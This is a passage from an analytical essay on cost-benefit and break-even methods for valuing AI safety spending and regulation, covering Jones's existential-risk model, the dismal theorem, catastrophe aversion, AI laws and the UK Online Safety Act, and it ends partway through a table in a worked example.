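The constant *k* sets how quickly spending reduces the avoidable part of the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. People have ten years to spend the money before the danger arrives, and they value only their own lives. Jones finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

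| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| 80% of the risk is avoidable | 20.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3 |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5 |

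The best amount to spend on safety can fall as spending becomes more effective. For example, it is lower if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, because less money is enough.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Actual spending worldwide was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, uses a different model and also supports spending heavily, at least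 10% of consumption each year.

### Problems with the calculation

Jones's percentages look too high even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. The formula appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten years, the best amount to spend would be zero in every row of the table, including the baseline, except the last, where it would be about 5% of GDP.

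Spending a lot can still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. But the result now ranges from nothing to trillions of dollars across probabilities that experts consider reasonable.

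The value of AI safety spending also depends on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce risk, and there is no evidence on that. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains Jones's framework, compares AI safety with airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. Researchers can use crash data to estimate how many lives airbags save, but Jones has to assume how much AI safety spending would reduce risk. The newsletter also discloses that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, though he wrote the paper before that.

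Some critics doubt that more spending on AI safety would have a positive effect. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, which won't happen because AI is too valuable. If that is right, the main loss from reducing the risk would be the forgone benefits of AI, most of which a model of safety budgets leaves out.

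Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but questions whether the VSL applies to extinction. She works out what Americans have implicitly paid to avoid extinction by asteroid. By her rough estimate, $3 billion of spending lowered the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000:

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life

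That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. People may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may misjudge tiny probabilities, or each country may hope another will pay. We can't tell which from asteroid budgets, so they are weak evidence of what society ought to spend, though better evidence of what it is likely to spend.

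The probability of extinction can also be challenged. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists biases that could distort expert surveys, including overconfidence and the wording of questions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives. An analyst can handle both objections by rerunning the calculation with a different probability.

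Even a correct calculation would show only that the people at risk should be willing to pay, and other uses of the money might do more good. Another commenter on the forum post notes that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, far less than the $10 million value Jones places on a life.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In Jones's model, the worst outcome has a fixed probability and causes a finite loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that without those limits, the expected loss can be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. In that case, cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

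The theorem concerns losses of wellbeing, which can grow much faster than losses of money. Losing $10,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and in the models Weitzman uses, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. But worse outcomes are rarer, so the expected loss depends on whether the probability falls faster than the harm rises.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version that makes this easy to see. It has one number for how quickly probability falls and another for how strongly people dislike losses. His two examples imply the following changes each time remaining consumption falls by a factor of ten:

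| | Probability | Harm | Contribution to expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter tail, milder dislike of losses | Falls 316-fold | Rises 32-fold | Falls tenfold |
| Heavier tail, stronger dislike of losses | Falls 100-fold | Rises 316-fold | Triples |

In the top row, worse disasters add less and less expected harm, so the total levels off. In the bottom row, each step towards total ruin adds about three times as much expected harm as the step before, so the total keeps growing and an analyst could get any answer by choosing where to stop.

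Weitzman argues that losses from disasters outside our experience tend to be heavy-tailed. We can't estimate precisely from past data how likely an unprecedented event is, and this uncertainty raises the forecast probability of extreme outcomes. To get a finite answer, he sets a limit on the harm, similar to the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. The result depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

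Nordhaus replies that the theorem needs special assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Few people would accept that, so he suggests treating extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their distribution did not seem to have a heavy enough tail for the theorem to apply, though past collapses provide little evidence about an event that has never happened.

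I find his point about policy the most useful for valuing a safety measure. Weitzman's theorem is about the expected harm from a disaster, but an analyst needs to know how much of that harm a measure prevents. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice between two asteroid defences. Similarly, if a misuse filter stops amateurs but not a hostile government, the worst attack by a government doesn't affect the filter's value.

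Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he says he is more committed to the basic idea than to the mathematics. Even if the expected loss is finite, it can depend mostly on how the analyst models extreme outcomes. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of harm function in his climate models, so an objection to its extreme results is also a reason to doubt those models.

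Both economists accept that tails can matter a lot, and Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether they do. He imagines a planner who decides how far from a fault line to allow buildings, first considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then adding ones that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter, but if it keeps growing, no calculation will give a stable answer. An analyst can test an AI safety measure the same way, by repeatedly raising the largest loss in the model tenfold and checking whether the net value stops changing.

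### Should catastrophes get extra weight?

Expected value treats 200 certain deaths and a 1-in-1-million chance of 200 million deaths as equally bad. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He therefore wants cost-benefit analysis to give such losses extra weight.

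The best argument for giving a catastrophe extra weight is that it does damage that a count of deaths misses. Hospitals, courts and food supplies might fail, and there might be nobody left to help the survivors. But an analyst could estimate that damage and add it to the loss, and applying the extra weight as well would then count the same harm twice.

Catastrophe aversion is economists' term for a preference for avoiding large losses of life even when the expected number of deaths is the same. People's intuitions about it depend on the case. The US president and vice-president avoid flying together so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that if a family of four had a choice of four planes, and one was defective but nobody knew which, they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but survivors are much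 less likely to be bereaved if the family flies together.

Surveys mostly find that people don't want to give catastrophes extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen found that people preferred the more catastrophic option, three found that they preferred the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. In one set of experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of people chose a gamble that might kill many over a smaller number of guaranteed deaths. A likely reason is that the gamble offers a chance that nobody dies.

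These preferences aren't very stable. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option when the results were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same results were described as deaths.

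The surveys are also hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk. They are decent evidence against giving extra weight to an accident that kills 100 people, but they provide little evidence about how people would weigh extinction.

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose two people each have an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one, but both might die. A planner who cares only about avoiding the larger loss would prefer that one of them, chosen in advance, dies for certain, which most people would find much worse.

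An analyst who still wants to give catastrophes extra weight should do so openly, as a separate step, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the weight. For example, raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 would count 1,000 deaths as about 4,000 and leave a single death unchanged. The extra weight may not be necessary, though. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the welfare of distant future generations.

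### Can small harms add up to a death?

Expected value also assumes that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. On the US Department of Transportation's injury scale, 333 minor injuries count as much as one death, but philosophers disagree about whether any such exchange rate makes sense.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. A rescue would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however many people are watching. On his view, an action has to be justifiable to each person it affects, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's. The viewers' complaints can't be added together, because nobody experiences the combined loss.

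Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), defends adding up all harms, and accepts that preventing enough headaches could be worth a life. He points out that most people already accept such trades. Few think it is wrong to allow faster driving, even though a lower speed limit would save lives and its main drawback would be longer journeys. He also argues that one death seems less bad than a large number of slightly lesser harms, that each of those seems less bad than a larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who denies that headaches can outweigh a death has to reject one of these steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

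Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He would add up smaller harms only when each is serious enough to compete with the worst harm at stake. A harm is serious enough if a person could reasonably put avoiding it themselves ahead of saving a stranger from the worst harm. On this view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death because someone may save their own legs before a stranger's life, but no number of headaches can because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

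The injury scale gives a way to compare the three views. It values 334 minor injuries, or ten serious ones, slightly above one death.

| View | 334 minor injuries or one death? | 10 serious injuries or one death? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norcross | Prevent the injuries, if the scale is right | Prevent the injuries, if the scale is right |
| Scanlon | Prevent the death | Unclear, because he leaves open whether somewhat lesser harms can count together |
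| Voorhoeve | Prevent the death | Prevent the injuries, if a serious injury is bad enough to compete |

Norcross needs only some number, which could be 333 or a million. Voorhoeve keeps most of the scale but has to draw a line somewhere on it. Suppose the line falls just below moderate injuries, 21 of which equal one death on the scale. Then 22 moderate injuries would outweigh a death, while a billion injuries just below the line would not.

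The views differ most on very small harms. If a false refusal costs a user $0.50, then 28.4 million of them cost as much as one death at the current VSL of $14.2 million. On Norcross's view, a filter that saves one life a year and causes 30 million false refusals isn't worth having, if those prices are right. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would keep the filter, at least when the choice is between a known person's life and other people's lost seconds.

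Usually, though, nobody knows in advance who will die, and that narrows the dispute. Suppose a million users each face a 1-in-1-million chance of death and a 400-in-1-million chance of a minor injury, and a company can remove only one of these risks. By the department's values, removing the risk of death is worth $14.20 to each user, and removing the risk of injury is worth $17.04. If users value the risks the same way, each would choose to remove the risk of injury, so it is hard to say who could object to the company doing that.

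Now suppose the whole risk of death falls on 1,000 users in a mental health crisis. Each faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and removing that risk is worth $14,200 to each. The expected number of deaths is still one, so the total hasn't changed and still favours preventing the injuries. But the total no longer reflects what each user would choose, and these 1,000 people have a strong complaint. Analysts should therefore report who bears the severe risks as well as how large they are. The speed limit example is less troubling because most of the people who benefit from faster driving also share the danger.

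### How the law draws the line

Two American state laws on advanced AI single out large disasters. New York's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". California's SB 53 uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths.

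The words "single incident" exclude cumulative harm, however large. A million separate frauds at the British average of £2,880 would cost about $3.7 billion but would not count as a catastrophe. A thousand deaths in 1,000 separate chatbot conversations would not count either. But one accident that seriously injured 51 people would count, although the injuries would be valued at only about $76 million on the Department of Transportation's scale. Even 51 deaths would be valued at about $724 million, which is less than the law's threshold for property damage.

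Legislators had a reasonable case for the narrow definition. Fraud, discrimination and unsafe products have their own laws, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws focus on harms such as bias. A disaster is also harder to remedy through fines and lawsuits, especially if the damages would bankrupt the company. But analysts shouldn't use the legal threshold to decide which harms matter most. In scenario models, most of the harm from AI-assisted cybercrime comes from attacks far below that threshold. A company that valued only the harms in these laws would assign almost no value to a filter that stopped those attacks.

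### One total, separate accounts or a cap

An analyst can put everything into one total, keep a separate account for each severity band, or set a limit on catastrophic risk and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis below it. Suppose a company can afford only one of two filters, one for scams and one for large cyberattacks. Experts think the cyberattack filter lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

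| Per year | Scam filter | Attack filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor harm averted | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected catastrophic harm averted | $0 | $0.1 million to $10 million |
| Cost | $3 million | $3 million |
| Net value | +$1 million | −$2.7 million to +$7.2 million |

To calculate a single total, the company must choose one probability. With a reduction of 1 in 10,000, the attack filter has a net value of minus $1.8 million and ranks below the scam filter. With a reduction of 1 in 2,000, it has a net value of plus $2.2 million and ranks above it. A company that uses single totals can compare any two measures, and people will notice if it values a death at $14 million in one decision and $1 million in the next. But a reader who sees only "+$2.2 million" can't tell that almost all of the benefit is a guess.

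Separate accounts keep the measured benefits apart from the guessed ones, as the table does, and let readers apply their own ethical views. Someone who agrees with Voorhoeve can ignore the lowest band when deaths are at stake, and someone who wants to give catastrophes extra weight can apply it to the highest band. But managers still have to weigh the bands against each other to decide which filter to buy, and they may do so inconsistently if nobody asks them to write down how.

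Under a cap, a company has to reduce any chance of catastrophe above the limit, whatever that costs. If the chance is below the limit, the company buys whichever filter has the higher value when only ordinary harm is counted. Nobody has to put a price on extinction, so the dismal theorem is no longer an obstacle. A cap also fits the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this principle already obliges governments to regulate AI's existential risk. However, the principle doesn't specify how high the cap should be.

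The AI Futures Project has proposed letting each leading AI company create an existential risk of at most 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and five such companies would together create a risk of about 45%. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk therefore needs a cap that covers the whole industry over the whole period.

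A cap may also be impossible to meet on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that has to keep its risk under roughly this limit without falling more than 12 months behind schedule. In the main scenario, the developer can do both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan estimates from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

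Gan also shows what a cap might cost. His scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. One policy that starts with a period of pure safety research cuts this to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports both results without converting the risk into money. This is sensible because the 75% is a judgement and almost any price put on human extinction would decide the answer.

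A cap doesn't remove the need to guess, either. The company with two filters still has to estimate its current risk to know whether it is above the limit, and experts whose estimates of a filter's effect differ a hundredfold are unlikely to agree on the current risk.

For most AI safety measures, I would start with separate accounts and then show a total for several probabilities of catastrophe. If a regulator has set a cap, the analyst should check that first. Otherwise, the minor and moderate bands come first because they have the best evidence. The scam filter is worth its cost on those bands alone, so the company can justify buying it without settling any argument about catastrophes. The attack filter loses $2.8 million a year on the same bands, and anyone who approves it should know that they are paying that much for a reduction in risk that nobody has measured.

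## Break-even analysis when the benefits are unknown

For many safety measures, as for the attack filter, the analyst knows the cost but can't estimate how much harm the measure will avert. Break-even analysis turns the calculation round. The analyst works out how effective the measure would have to be for its benefits to equal its costs, then asks whether it is likely to be that effective:

break-even effectiveness = yearly cost of the measure ÷ yearly harm it could reduce

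Suppose a bank is considering a system that warns customers about AI-generated scams. The system would cost $3 million a year, and the scams cost customers $60 million a year, so it breaks even if it prevents 5% of the losses. It is probably worth buying if similar warnings at another bank prevented 10%, and probably not if they prevented only 2%. If nobody has tested anything similar, the analyst knows to look for evidence of at least a 5% reduction but can't yet say whether the bank should buy the system.

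An analyst can solve for other unknowns in the same way, such as the value of stopping one harmful request or the chance of a catastrophe. For example, Mondaq reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency will still estimate how much pollution its air rules prevent, but will no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents 10,000 tonnes of pollution breaks even if preventing each tonne is worth $10,000.

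### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires about 25,100 online platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act is a good test of break-even analysis, even though it isn't an AI law, because it targets many frequent harms and officials couldn't estimate how many it would prevent.

The government's impact assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), puts the cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, or £345 million a year. Extra content moderation accounts for about £1.9 billion of the total. To break even, the Act has to cut the harms that officials could price by 1.3%, with a range of 0.9% to 1.7% that mostly reflects uncertainty about costs. Those figures imply the yearly harm:

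£345 million ÷ 1.3% ≈ £26.5 billion

Total harm in the assessment is £254 billion over ten years. The £2.97 billion cost is 1.2% of that total. The official threshold is slightly higher because officials assume that the Act prevents nothing in its first year.

They also calculate the ratio of benefits to costs for three possible reductions in harm:

| Reduction in harm | Benefit a year | Benefits ÷ costs |
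| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | £265 million | 0.8 |
| 3% | £795 million | 2.3 |
| 5% | £1,325 million | 3.8 |

The three percentages are illustrations and not forecasts.

### Which harms make up the total

| Harm | Cases a year | Cost per case | Ten-year cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberstalking | 807,000 | £30,800 | £218 billion | 86% |
| Fraud through content that users post | 1.6 million | About £1,600 | £18.9 billion | 7% |
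| Child sexual abuse involving physical contact | No estimate | No estimate | £7.6 billion | 3% |
| Cyberbullying of children aged 10–15 | 912,000 | £673 | £5.9 billion | 2% |
| Illegal drug sales | No estimate | No estimate | £3.9 billion | 2% |
| Modern slavery | 90 | About £330,000 | £0.3 billion | 0.1% |
| Racially or religiously aggravated violence | 1,728 | £6,270–14,800 | £0.1 billion | Under 0.1% |

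Fraud and cyberbullying, which are common and have a fairly low cost per case, make up about 10% of the total. Child sexual abuse and modern slavery, the most serious harms, make up about 3%. Cyberstalking, which the department treats as both common and serious, makes up almost all of the rest.

That treatment is questionable. The number of victims comes from a crime survey that asked people whether anyone had sent them more than one obscene or threatening message, or had repeatedly posted personal, obscene or threatening information about them. The cost per victim comes from a Home Office study of stalking in general, and about three quarters of it is emotional harm. Officials combined the two because a stalking charity had found that cyberstalking does as much psychological damage as offline stalking.

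This may well be true of people whom someone has stalked online for months. But the survey also counts a person who got two threatening messages from a stranger, and £30,800 is about five times the £6,270 that the assessment assigns to a case of racially or religiously aggravated violence without injury. I recalculated the threshold with lower values:

| Average cost per cyberstalking victim | Ten-year harm, all types | Break-even reduction |
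| --- | --- | --- |
| £30,800 | £254 billion | 1.3% |
| £3,080 | £58 billion | 5.7% |
| Cyberstalking left out | £37 billion | 9% |

The survey question also covers harassment by email. The department removed email scams from its fraud estimate because the Act doesn't cover them, but it didn't remove email harassment from its cyberstalking estimate.

Other choices make the total too low. Officials left out terrorism, children's exposure to pornography, the bullying of adults and child abuse without physical contact because they had too little data to price them. The department therefore calls its approach very conservative and says the true threshold is probably much lower. This is fair for harms the Act can reduce, but adding a harm that the Act barely affects would lower the threshold without making the Act more useful.

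### Why a low threshold proves little

The Act's own threshold shows the problem, because it fell between 2022 and 2024 without any new evidence about whether the Act would work. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the UK government's impact assessments, compares the assessments from those two years in *The Online Safety Act 2023* (RPC, 2024). The estimated cost rose from £2.5 billion to £2.8 billion, excluding some costs to government, and Parliament narrowed the Act by removing duties to protect adults from legal but harmful content. Yet the threshold fell from 2.1% to 1.3% because the estimate of total harm rose from £135 billion to £254 billion, mainly due to the new count of cyberstalking victims.

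The department admits that evidence on the Act's likely effect is limited. Similar laws abroad were too new or had not been fully evaluated. The assessment lists ways the Act could reduce harm, but some of its evidence is counts of removed content, which, like counts of blocked requests, don't measure how many incidents were averted. For example, it cites the nearly 1.4 million videos that YouTube took down in 2020 after users reported them.

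An analyst can still check whether the threshold is plausible. A 1.3% cut spread evenly across the harms would mean about 10,500 fewer cyberstalking victims, 20,000 fewer frauds and 12,000 fewer bullied children each year. In the Twitter trial described earlier, a simple prompt reduced offensive replies by 6.4%. American age-verification laws reduced time on adult websites by 8%, even after many users had moved to other sites. Neither study measured victims, but 1.3% looks achievable on that evidence, though I would be much less confident about 9%.

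Break-even appraisals of AI-specific rules are hard to find, but the same problem would arise. Imagine a rule that requires misuse filters on AI models and costs $100 million a year. The threshold depends on which harm the analyst divides by:

| Harm in the calculation | Yearly total | Break-even reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cybercrime | $500 billion | 0.02% |
| Cybercrime added by one unfiltered public model | $67.9 billion | 0.15% |
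| The tenth of that added harm that attackers couldn't cause with other models | $6.8 billion | 1.5% |

The first two totals come from the cybercrime estimates discussed earlier, and the one-tenth share is invented. The analyst should use the last total, because the rest of the harm would happen with or without the rule. The UK assessment doesn't meet this standard, because police flag a crime as online if any part of it took place online, even if it would have happened anyway.

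### Criticism of the assessment

RPC rated the assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating covers only the estimates of costs to business and the analysis of small firms. It rated the wider cost-benefit analysis "satisfactory" and noted little evidence that the Act would reach its threshold.

The committee also pointed out that most of the harms in the calculation are already crimes, and asked why existing enforcement wasn't enough. Preventing these crimes still counts as a benefit, but the baseline should include what the police and the platforms would have done without the Act.

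Another of its criticisms concerns a cheaper version of the law, with a narrower scope, that the government had considered at the consultation stage. It would have cost about 20% less, but the 2024 assessment compares the Act only with doing nothing. Suppose the cheaper version would have cut harm by 1.5% and the full Act cuts it by 1.6%:

Cheaper version: £398 million − £276 million = £122 million a year

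Full Act: £424 million − £345 million = £79 million a year

Both scopes pass the break-even test, but the narrower one is better because it is cheaper. To justify the wider scope, the government would need to show that it prevents at least another 0.26% of the harm.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, found the same weakness in an American rule to prevent prison rape. The proposed standards passed their break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stronger ones. The Department of Justice refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious. He argues that break-even analysis made the refusal easier by presenting the decision as a choice between the proposed rule and no rule.

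Outside critics have focused on the costs that the UK government left out. *The Flawed Economics of Online Harms Regulation*, a blog post about an earlier cost-benefit article that used the government's figures, argues that the threat of large fines will lead platforms to remove lawful posts, reducing people's freedom of expression and the value they get from the internet. The 2024 assessment puts no money value on wrongly removed posts, which are much like false refusals, or on lost privacy.

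The department replies that platforms must consider free expression when they design their safety systems, and must let users appeal against removals. Ofcom judges those systems as a whole, so a platform has less reason to delete every doubtful post. The Act could increase free expression, because abuse silences some people. In an international survey of female journalists, 38% said they had censored themselves in response to online abuse.

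These are good reasons to think the loss is smaller than critics fear, but they don't show that it is zero. The analyst can therefore add a range of values for the loss to the costs. If 50 million users each lost lawful content and privacy worth £5 a year, the annual cost would rise by £250 million and the threshold would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%. At £50 each, the threshold would be about 11%.

### What US guidance and courts require

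The US government's main guidance on regulatory analysis is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office first issued in 2003. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that the Biden administration completed an update in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, so the 2003 version applies again. Under that version, agencies should consider a "threshold analysis", another name for break-even analysis, when they can't quantify important effects.

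As Farber notes, the guidance treats break-even analysis as one aid to a decision, not as a test that a rule must pass. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) similarly treats the weight given to unquantified benefits as largely a value judgement for the president and appointed officials, which analysts can only help them make.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give break-even analysis a bigger role. He suggests that agencies use known values, such as the value of a statistical life (VSL), to look for upper and lower bounds on benefits they can't price. It would seem extravagant, for instance, to value one person's wheelchair access more highly than a life. Farber objects that the two values measure different things. The VSL is based on wages, while the case for wheelchair access may rest on what the whole population would pay for fairness.

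Farber also warns that officials may set the upper bound too low because they dismiss unlikely disasters. Suppose a measure costs $3 million, with a 90% chance of averting $1 million in harm and a 10% chance of averting $50 million. An analyst who asks only whether the measure will probably break even would reject it, even though its expected benefit is $5.9 million.

Farber describes one alternative, which is to take a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. For the attack filter, those were plus $7.2 million and minus $2.7 million a year. With 60% of the weight on the worst result, the average is plus $1.3 million, which beats the scam filter's $1 million. With 80%, it is minus $0.7 million. The company still has to choose the weight, but everyone can see how cautious it is being.

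A break-even claim without supporting evidence may also fail in court. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) describe a growing number of cases in which judges required agencies to show that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a fishing rule because its benefits were insignificant next to its financial and privacy costs. In 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out a rule on reporting planned mergers, partly because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't adequately shown that the benefits were in proportion to the costs. Graham and Noe, who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, welcome this trend. If it continues, an agency that says its AI rule needs to prevent only 1% of some harm will probably have to show evidence that the rule can do so.

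### When to wait for better data

More data are worth paying for only if they could change the decision. The bank's $3 million warning system, for example, has to prevent 5% of $60 million in scam losses to break even. If the bank thinks the system will prevent between 6% and 10%, it should buy it now, because any result in that range would lead to the same choice.

Suppose instead that the system is equally likely to prevent 2% or 10% of the losses. The bank would then either lose $1.8 million a year or gain $3 million, an average gain of $0.6 million. It expects to use the system for five years. It could learn which figure is right from a one-year study costing $500,000, and would drop the system if the figure is 2%. The table shows expected net values in millions of dollars.

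| Option | Year 1 | Years 2–5 | Study | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy now and never check | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Run a small trial, then decide | 0 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Give it to half the customers, measure, then decide | 0.3 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 5.8 |

Waiting is better than buying blind, because the bank has a 50% chance of avoiding four years of losses:

gain from waiting = (chance the data change the decision × loss avoided) − cost of the study − net value lost while waiting

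50% × $7.2 million − $0.5 million − $0.6 million = $2.5 million

The partial rollout does slightly better still, because some customers are protected while the bank learns. It works only if covering fewer customers costs less and the bank can easily cancel. Waiting is less attractive when the harm is too rare for a study to detect, when harm during the delay would be irreversible, or when AI will change so much during the study that the results no longer apply.

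The official figures for the Online Safety Act favoured going ahead. Each year of delay forgoes a net benefit of £450 million if the Act cuts harm by 3%, but saves £80 million if it cuts harm by only 1%. If those are the only two possibilities, the government should go ahead as long as the chance of a 3% cut is above 15%. The department saw no way to run a large trial whose results would reliably apply to the whole internet, so it plans to review the Act within five years instead.

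But that calculation depends on the £30,800 cost per cyberstalking victim. If the true average is a tenth of that, even a 3% cut would be worth only about £180 million a year, well below the £345 million cost. A survey asking victims how long the harassment lasted and how it affected them would cost very little compared with £2.97 billion, and could change the threshold more than anything else in the assessment.

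## A worked valuation from start to finish

In this example, a company has an AI agent that shops, books travel and manages files for consumers. The company is deciding whether to run a safety programme for one year. The programme consists of a check that pauses the agent before it makes an unusual payment or deletes anything, and a filter that refuses requests that look like misuse. All the inputs are made up, and they are round numbers so that a reader can redo each step by hand.

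### Measured benefits and costs

Users give the agent 2 billion tasks a year. With the programme, 2 in every 10,000 tasks end in a minor incident, compared with the 3 in 10,000 that would without it, so it averts 200,000 minor incidents a year. The other rows of the table use the same subtraction, for the reasons given in "Estimating how many incidents a measure averts".

| Severity | Incidents without the programme | Incidents with it | Averted | Unit value | Benefit |
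| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | $40 | $8 million |
| Moderate | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | $5,000 | $4 million |
| Severe | 3 | 2 | 1 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | | | 200,801 | | $15 million |

A typical minor incident wastes an hour of the user's time, which is worth $40. ("Putting a money value on a minor harm" covers where such values come from.)

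The programme costs $10 million in staff and computing. It also wrongly blocks 15 million harmless tasks, or 0.75% of the total. Each false refusal takes up 36 seconds of the user's time, worth $0.40 at the same $40 an hour. These refusals count as costs for the reasons given in "Counting the costs, including false refusals and delay".

$15 million − $10 million − (15 million × $0.40) = −$1 million

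Minor incidents make up 99.6% of the averted incidents but only 53% of the benefit. The one severe incident averted accounts for another 20%, and that count of one is the least reliable number in the table. If the company would normally average three severe incidents a year, it would have two or fewer in 42% of years by chance. One year's records therefore can't show whether the programme averted any.

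The calculation also assumes that the whole $10 million recurs every year. If $3 million of it were a one-off cost of building the system, the second year's net value would be plus $2 million. A one-year valuation can therefore undervalue a programme with high setup costs. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK finance ministry's guide to appraisal, officials should count costs and benefits over a proposal's whole lifetime and ignore money already spent when deciding what to do next.

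### How far each input would have to move

A result of minus $1 million on costs of $16 million is close to zero, so the next step is to see how easily it could change sign. An analyst can repeat the break-even analysis for each input in turn, and the break-even points are called switching values. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works one out for an imaginary project with a net value of £582,000 and an initial investment of £2 million. The investment could rise to £2.582 million before the net value reached zero.

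The table gives switching values for the agent programme, along with an invented plausible range for each input.

| Input | Assumed | Plausible range | Net value across the range | Switching value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
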